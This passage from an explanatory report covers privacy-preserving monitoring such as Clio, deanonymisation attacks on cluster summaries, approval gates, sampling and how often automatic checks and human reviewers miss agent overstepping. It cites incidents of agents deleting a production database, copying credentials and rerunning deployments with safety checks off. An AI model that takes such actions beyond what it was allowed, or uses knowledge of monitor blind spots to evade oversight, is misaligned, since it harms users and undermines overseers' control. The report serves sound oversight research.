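The models have instructions to omit private information from the summaries and the group descriptions. Clio also discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any description that still contains private information.

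Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. They used a five-point scale, on which scores of 1 and 2 meant that the text could identify a person or a specific group. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. No group description scored 3 or below.

A model also did the scoring. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the private examples contained fictional details that the researchers had inserted. Those details may be easier to spot than a revealing combination of ordinary facts.

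Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations on ordinary topics into the right category, and 84% of a similar set on harmful topics. Anthropic staff also read 200 real conversations to check the summaries, and found 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics. So to check that its summaries are reliable, a company still needs people to read some private conversations.

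Clio is good at finding coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but they stood out as a group, and staff investigated and banned the accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 harmful ones. If a group needs at least 50 conversations, Clio would either discard these 25, even if they were all alike, or group them with harmless ones.

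When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The privacy figures therefore don't cover the use of Clio that most resembles safety review.

### Can outsiders recover private facts from the groups?

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use Clio to study about 250,000 conversations each without seeing any of them. It also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the privacy researchers could not identify anyone in the two weeks they had. However, they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from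 the project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will also make rare behaviour harder to find.

Annamalai and colleagues tested a more active attacker, who plants conversations so that Clio reveals something about a target. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models, the attack found the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess. A more cautious version answered in only 17% of cases but was right every time it did. In a related test, 163 group descriptions revealed a disease. Clio's privacy-checking model flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible score.

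The attack was much less effective on larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations, it recovered the disease in only 2% of cases using Claude models, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, because outsiders learn a study's dates only afterwards and Clio analyses a random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance. Random sampling still protects the target considerably, because the attack fails if the target's conversation isn't in the sample. If a service handles 300 million conversations a month and Clio samples 250,000, a particular conversation has a less than 0.1% chance of being included.

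Hiding the conversations also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes assume the worst, such as calling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

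### Can mathematics guarantee privacy?

Clio's privacy depends partly on how well its models follow instructions, so nobody can prove a limit on what it leaks. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a similar system at Google with differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the results. Let *M* be the system, and let *x* and *x*′ be any two datasets that differ by one conversation. For every set of possible results *E*, the system must satisfy

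P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*) + *δ*

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* give stronger privacy. If *ε* is 0.04 and *δ* is negligible, one conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely.

Urania adds random noise when it groups conversations and counts each group's members, and it drops groups that seem too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's description from the top keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so it can't repeat names from them.

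Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They did not look at any individual prompt or image, and they kept *ε* at or below 0.04 for all their aggregate statistics.

Differential privacy is suited to learning what many people do, but not to finding one dangerous session, because its guarantee hides harmful conversations as well as innocent ones. Suppose an alarm monitors the results and goes off 90% of the time when a particular harmful conversation is in the data. If *ε* is 0.04 and *δ* is negligible, the formula means that the alarm must also go off at least 86% of the time when that conversation is absent. A better model could not fix this, because the limit follows from the definition of differential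 privacy.

The guarantee also covers a single conversation, not everything a person has written. If a user has 100 conversations in the data, together they could make a result up to e⁴ (about 55) times as likely.

Statistics that cover one attribute at a time can also hide combinations. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several differentially private methods, notes that most existing work examines each attribute separately. Such results might show that 2% of sessions change a supplier's bank details and 3% come from new accounts, but not how many sessions are in both groups.

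### What do opt-in samples and access limits protect?

A company can restrict human review to users who agree to it. Reviewers can then see those users' complete sessions without seeing anyone else's. But people with something to hide are less likely to agree. If one user in 1,000 is abusive, and 20% of ordinary users but only 2% of abusive ones opt in, only about one user in 10,000 in the sample will be abusive, and reviewers would underestimate the rate of abuse by a factor of ten.

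Access limits reduce how many people can open a session, but don't change what authorised reviewers see. They can also exclude the person best able to judge the session, such as a security engineer outside the approved team. Access logs discourage misuse only if somebody checks them.

Keeping records for a short time limits how much a thief or a curious employee can find. A service with 10 million sessions a day would hold 300 million if it kept them for 30 days, compared with about 11 billion if it kept them for three years. But reviewers would lose evidence of harm that develops slowly. If someone sends a shop one false invoice every two months, a 30-day record never contains more than one. And if the company closes a user's account by mistake and she appeals on day 40, the session that would clear her may already have been deleted.

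### Does the GDPR require reviewers to see less or more?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains reasons both to limit what reviewers see and to keep human review. Its principle of data minimisation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

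A person's approval of a decision may not satisfy Article 22 if that person can't judge the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, treats a decision based "solely" on automated processing as one that lacks meaningful human intervention.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gave more detailed guidance in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the people overseeing a system need all the information necessary to understand and evaluate its decisions. The firm's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025) lists as a myth the belief that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it.

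These requirements are compatible in principle, because any evidence a reviewer needs counts as "necessary" for the review. Someone who reconsiders a loan refusal can see the applicant's income and debts but not her holiday photographs. This standard is harder to apply to an agent, because the company has to decide what is necessary before anyone knows what went wrong. The account number on an invoice may seem unnecessary, for example, but a reviewer needs to see it to find out that it is wrong.

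In a checklist published in May, the EDPS (2026) recommends matching oversight to the risk, with more formal and robust processes where people's rights are at high risk and lighter ones elsewhere. Under this approach, a reviewer could see full details before a large payment and masked details for a routine change. The checklist is written for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond them. It leaves organisations considerable discretion. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither law adequately addresses the quality of human oversight.

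Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover most of what agents do, such as renaming a file, because these actions have no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. But it may cover automatic screening. If a check closes an account that someone depends on for work, the account holder may have a right to ask a person to reconsider, and the reviewer would probably have to read the conversation.

### Does automatic screening protect privacy or extend surveillance?

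In automatic screening, software examines sessions and passes only some of them to people. This reduces the number of people who read private material, but the software still processes every session it screens. The GDPR's definition of processing covers automated operations, including storage and analysis, so a company needs a legal basis for screening even if no employee looks at the results. Statistics fall outside the GDPR if they are anonymous, but the company must process personal data to produce them.

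Human readers can do things with private information that a filter normally can't, such as gossip about it. So if a company would otherwise have people read a large random sample, replacing most of that reading with software screening improves privacy.

The opposing argument is that most sessions go unread because human review is slow and expensive, and that automated screening removes this limit. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations for $48.81. At the earlier rate of three minutes each, human reviewers would need 5,000 hours. At Clio's price, a service could analyse 10 million conversations a day for about $4,900, although long agent sessions would cost much more.

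Screening can also create new information about people, such as a score for how suspicious a user seems. Analysts can change what the software looks for by editing a question, so a company that screens for fraud could later screen for political opinions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that systems like Clio could threaten civil liberties and that users may find them invasive. They point to strict access controls, limited data collection and a design that does not support analysis by location as safeguards. The company could change any of these, and users would have little way to check.

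The two sides disagree partly because they compare screening with different alternatives. Screening improves privacy if it replaces human reading, but reduces it if the company would otherwise have read or stored nothing. Anthropic's decision to end zero-retention arrangements for its most capable models reduces the affected customers' privacy, although its automatic systems may still expose them less than human readers would.

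How much privacy software screening protects depends on what happens after the software flags a session. If it flags thousands of innocent people each day and reviewers open every flagged session in full, much of the exposure remains. If reviewers start with a summary and open the original only when they need it, they will see fewer people's private messages but miss some harm that the summary leaves out.

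## Which decisions should still reach a person, and what should check the rest?

Reviewers cannot read everything an agent does, so an organisation has to choose which decisions they see. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements: a person approves actions in advance, a person reviews them afterwards, or the agent works alone until it reaches something risky and then asks a person. An organisation can combine these by reserving advance approval for actions that could do serious damage and would be hard to reverse.

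### When is it worth asking a person?

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *c* the chance that the reviewer would catch it, and *L* the loss if it goes ahead, after any repair. If asking costs *k* in the reviewer's time, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose each prompt takes the programmer one minute to review and she catches half of all harmful requests. A bad rename takes two minutes to reverse, so asking about renames wouldn't save time even if every one were bad. Deleting a branch with two weeks of a colleague's work loses 80 hours, so asking about deletions saves time on average if more than one in 2,400 is harmful. But if she can restore a deleted branch from a copy in ten minutes, asking saves time only if more than one in five is harmful.

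The formula leaves out the harmless actions she refuses by mistake and the attention that each extra prompt takes away from the others, so it understates the drawbacks of asking her.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into tiers by risk. The agent may read low-risk material freely while the system keeps a log, and software checks medium-risk operations. The owner must give fresh approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments (putting new software into use). The paper calls the right number of prompts an unresolved research question, because too many lead people to approve mechanically, and with too few the agent may ask only after it has taken an irreversible step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a prompt this late notifies the person but doesn't give her control.

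Without a rule for choosing cases, people may try to check all of them. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, which undermined the efficiency gain. Some participants looked at tests with full marks, no marks or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse, which selects for a high *p*. Some looked for students who had failed because the AI gave them too few points, which selects for a high *L*.

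### Which of six actions should a coding agent ask about?

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which fixed rules block some actions outright, other rules allow low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. As an illustration, the table sorts six actions this way. The last four come from incidents that Anthropic has recorded with its own agents.

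| Action | Can anyone reverse it? | Possible damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code | Nothing to reverse | Low, if the code contains no passwords | Allow |
| Rename a function | Yes, from the project's saved history | Low | Allow |
| Copy an engineer's login token to a shared computer cluster | No, since others may already have it | High | Refuse |
| Repeat a failed deployment with its safety check switched off | Sometimes | High | Refuse |
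| Delete old branches on the shared server | Only if somebody has a copy | High for anyone still using them | Ask |
| Change the structure of a live customer database | Rarely in full | High | Ask |

Copying a colleague's token and changing a database are both dangerous, but programmers often have a good reason to change a database and almost never have one to copy the token. Asking for approval to copy the token would mostly give an inattentive reviewer a chance to approve it by mistake. A programmer with an unusual reason can still copy it herself. Only the programmer knows whether she meant the live or the test database, so the agent has to ask her before changing it.

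### What happens if the sorting is wrong?

Sorting actions before review moves much of the risk from the reviewer to whatever decides which actions she sees. If the sorting step sends her 60% of the harmful actions and she catches 90% of those, she stops 54% of all harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would raise that only to 60%, while better sorting that sent her 90% of the harmful actions would raise it to 81%. She also gets no sign of the harmful actions that the sorting step misses, because they never reach her.

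Fixed rules cannot express much of how people want decisions sorted. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the written security instructions that developers give a coding agent and looked for built-in controls that could enforce them. An automated count found a match for 16.6% of the instructions, but a comparison with human labels suggested the true share was well below that. A rule can block a particular file or command, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because someone or something has to recognise that a piece of text is secret.

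A model can make such judgements, but different reviewers may want different answers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model label 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one considered 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers were simulated and the actions deliberately difficult, so the figure doesn't measure how much people disagree. But the results suggest that a third of the difficult actions could be sorted differently depending on whose risk tolerance is built into the sorting step.

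### Is it better to approve a plan or each action?

A programmer who answers 40 prompts at 30 seconds each spends 20 minutes, but she might read the agent's plan in three. The plan also shows the steps together, so she can notice when steps that would look harmless in separate prompts are harmful in combination. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing users the plan in advance and also letting them pause the agent or take over, since a plan can't cover everything that changes while the agent works.

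Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. However, a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another design.

A 39% rejection rate alone can't show whether plan review catches danger. A user who rejected 39% of plans for reasons of taste, without thinking about safety, would also reject about 39% of harmful plans by coincidence, and the agent might include the harmful step again in its revised plan. To find out whether it does, a company could add a harmful step to some plans and compare their rejection rate with that of otherwise similar plans. If users rejected 80% of the altered plans and 39% of the others, they would clearly be noticing the added step.

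Plans also leave out details that the agent discovers only later, such as which branches a rule will delete. After the programmer approves the plan, the agent could do the harmless steps, then show her one list of the branches it is about to delete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this kind of batch review as a form of oversight. Reading one list of twelve branches takes less time than answering twelve prompts, and she can see which name doesn't belong.

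### What do access limits and undo add?

Access limits don't depend on anyone's attention. An agent that cannot write to the live database cannot delete it, even if a tired user approves the command. Wang and colleagues found in April 2026 that 16 of 21 production agent systems let users limit the agent's scope, and 15 used approval while the agent was running.

These limits tend to loosen as users click "always allow", and Wang and colleagues note that these systems don't tighten them again when the task ends. They say Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 because an overly broad configuration let it write to live data during a development task.

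Strict limits also block useful work. An agent without internet access can't download a missing software package. Limits also can't separate good uses of access from bad ones. An agent correcting customer records needs permission to change them, and it can use the same permission to corrupt them.

Undo limits the damage from a mistake but does not prevent the mistake. Version control, which saves earlier versions of a project's files, lets a programmer inspect an agent's edits later and reverse them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the commands an agent runs. The paper's system, Caper, saves a snapshot, runs the command in an isolated environment and records its effects. A separate model then judges whether those effects fit the user's request. If they do, Caper keeps them. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

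Running the command first reveals effects that its text may hide, as with the setup script. Across 682 test tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. These tests compared automatic systems, so they don't show how well a person would judge the same record of effects.

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked password, so Caper blocks outgoing network access while it tests a command. Restoring also works only if somebody notices the problem in time. A team that keeps backups for two weeks and finds corrupted records after three has no clean backup to restore. Restoring a backup may also erase good work that people have done since it was made.

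### What does a random sample miss?

People can later review a sample of the actions that went ahead without approval. Random sampling finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If reviewers read a random 1% of sessions, the chance that they read at least one of *n* harmful sessions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Harmful sessions | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
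| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If ten sessions are harmful, the sample most likely contains none of them. Reviewers would have to read about 26% of all sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one. They must also recognise the harm. If they catch 75% of the harmful sessions in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls from 9.6% to 7.3%.

Finding no harm in a sample of sessions is weak reassurance. If 1% of sessions were harmful, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time. So reviewers who find nothing in 300 sessions can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. A company with 10,000 sessions could still have as many as 100 harmful ones.

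Reviewers can do much better by sampling risky sessions more heavily. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 sessions touched live systems, and that these include eight of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers who read 50 of the 200 and 50 of the others have about a 90% chance of including a harmful session, while reading no more than they would in a plain 1% sample. But if all ten harmful sessions were among the other 9,800, the chance would be only 5%. The random part of the sample is small but important because it can reveal mistakes in how the sessions were sorted by risk.

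At the largest AI companies, people review far less than 1% of what agents do. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. They estimate that those 50 represent at most 0.0001% of all activity on the platform. Software filters and summarises the flagged records first, so the 50 should be much more suspicious than a random selection. But Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

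Review after an action may also come too late to limit the damage. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Measuring only how fast reviewers open flagged cases would have left out most of that delay.

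A sudden incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and the reviewers read 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all. A company would presumably assign more people, but the new reviewers would need time to learn what to look for.

### How does an automatic check compare with people?

An automatic check can examine actions as they happen, which people cannot do at this scale. By November 2026, Anthropic's check was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If the check repeatedly blocks an agent, the decision goes to the user.

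When Anthropic introduced the check in March 2026, it reported that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions, or about 40. The check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user authorised. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to detect too. It also can't show how often people catch overstepping, because some actions are in the set only because a person caught them.

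Apart from its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's main comparison between manual approval and its automatic check comes from real use in May and June 2026. The company took sessions flagged by its safety systems, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

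This difference may reflect who used each mode. Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, and users with more at stake may have kept manual approval, so their mistakes would have been more serious in either mode. The model that graded the sessions may also have made errors, and the post does not report that people checked its grades.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so two modes with the same amount of harm could produce them, as the invented figures below show.

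| | Manual approval | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if, for example, agents worked for longer without prompts and set off more false alarms as a result. Anthropic has not published the number of sessions in each mode or how many it flagged, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. The result is consistent with the check being safer than typical manual approval, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

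*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). The paper attributes this result to a workload very different from the one behind Anthropic's 17%.

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. One reason follows from the earlier formula: when *L* is very large, review can be worth the reviewer's time even if she catches only a modest share of harmful actions, provided she does not block or spoil too many good ones.

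### Can an AI aid improve human review?

Review may work better if people get help finding the evidence they need. The best example is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment in which people reviewed debt cases from Los Angeles. A court there can rule for the company collecting a debt if the person being sued does not respond. Court staff have about four minutes on average to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Among 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it entirely.

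The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI aid. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The aid recommended an answer on each requirement and linked that answer to the exact quotes or tables in the case file that supported it.

Students with the aid got about 94% of requirements right, compared with 88% for the others, a gain of 5.3 percentage points before rounding. They also took 26% less time per requirement. The clearest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment, where checking a quoted date is much faster than finding it.

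Students with the aid caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the amount claimed was inconsistent, while those without it caught 11, so the aid did not simply make students approve more. Of 11 more serious defects, they caught nine and eight respectively, too close to show a difference. Students sometimes accepted wrong recommendations but caught most of them. They also did one to three points better than the aid alone on six of the seven requirements, though this could be due to chance.

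These results are much better than those of Recchia and colleagues, whose research suggestions didn't help non-experts judge a model's answers. A likely reason is that the court aid pointed students to evidence in the file, which they were trained to judge, while the non-experts had to find and judge evidence in an unfamiliar field. A person reviewing an agent's actions might get similar help from a prompt that quoted the user's instruction next to the list of files the agent would delete.

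The study is limited as evidence about agents. People had written the case files, so the students were not reviewing an AI system's actions. The students also had less experience than court staff and more than twice as much time per case. Because so few cases were defective, the study is better evidence about accuracy and speed than about how often reviewers catch serious errors.

### How could an organisation test its reviewers?

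Other fields already measure catch rates by planting cases with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues describe two examples from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must analyse test samples alongside patients' samples, without knowing the correct results, or face sanctions.

They propose testing the oversight of AI agents by planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a change that secretly creates a way into a system, and measuring the share that gets past both the automatic monitors and the people. Placing the flaws directly in the reviewers' queue would measure only *c*, the reviewers' catch rate. Placing them in the agents' work instead measures *s* × *c*, which also accounts for harmful actions that the sorting step never sends to anyone.

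A useful test needs many planted flaws. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, their catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. If they catch 150 of 200, it runs from about 69% to 80%. Reviewers would have to spend time on all 200, and somebody would have to make sure none of the planted flaws reached a real product.

Planted cases can also make reviewers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure in which an AI system follows instructions to sabotage research in a controlled environment. It rates the measure's feasibility as low to moderate, and cautions that a high detection rate in that environment would not mean a company's oversight is as effective in practice. Real sabotage may look different from anything the testers invented.

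Companies have already tested their automatic checks in this way. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check by planting synthetic attacks in records of coding agents' work. Anthropic reports that the check missed 12% of the attacks before it was improved and 7% afterwards. Apollo's paper *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers at AI companies. Apollo does such testing and so has an interest in more of it, but the gap matters because the reviewers are meant to catch what the automatic checks miss.

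A catch rate also leaves out what reviewers do after they notice a problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort it takes, and whether the organisation recovers. If a reviewer notices a bad database change but then restores the wrong backup, it still counts as a catch despite the poor outcome.

### How many cases should reach a reviewer?

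An organisation that knows how well its reviewers perform can use this to decide how much to send them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* explores this in a simulation with no human participants. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%.

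| Requests before accuracy falls | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything is less safe than leaving about a third of the actions to the automatic guard. This follows from the assumption that reviewers get steadily worse, as the paper acknowledges. If a real reviewer tired more slowly, or missed a constant share from the start, the safest share to escalate would be different. The simulation shows why an organisation should measure how its reviewers' catch rate changes with workload, but the simulated percentages don't show what the limit should be.

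Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a more general method for setting the limit. They tested it on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. An AI agent answers each question and states its confidence, and a clinician reviews the answers below a chosen level. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

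The method uses one set of cases to find the cheapest confidence level that meets a target, then tests that level on a separate set. Without the separate set, a level that happened to suit the first set could look more reliable than it is.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. One agent was right 72.8% of the time and another 72.5%, but to reach a target accuracy of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's answers and only 29.6% of the second's. People can review fewer answers when an agent's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

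The method can also be used to calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which an arrangement would still meet its target. Suppose the system accepts 65% of answers, 82% of which are right, and sends the other 35% to people. To reach 76% overall, reviewers must settle at least 65% of their cases correctly, before any allowance for sampling error. If planted cases show that they manage only 50%, the organisation needs better reviewers, a better agent or a lower target. Chatrath and colleagues let users either measure the reviewers' success rate or assume one. A result based on an assumed rate models the arrangement without testing the reviewers, who may well also struggle with the cases the agent is unsure about.

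An organisation may also want to change the limit as it gains experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests relaxing approval for agents that have demonstrated reliability. An agent needs a long record to demonstrate that it avoids rare, serious failures. Like a clean sample of 300 sessions, a record of 300 deployments without a fault is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so the old version's record is only partial evidence about it.
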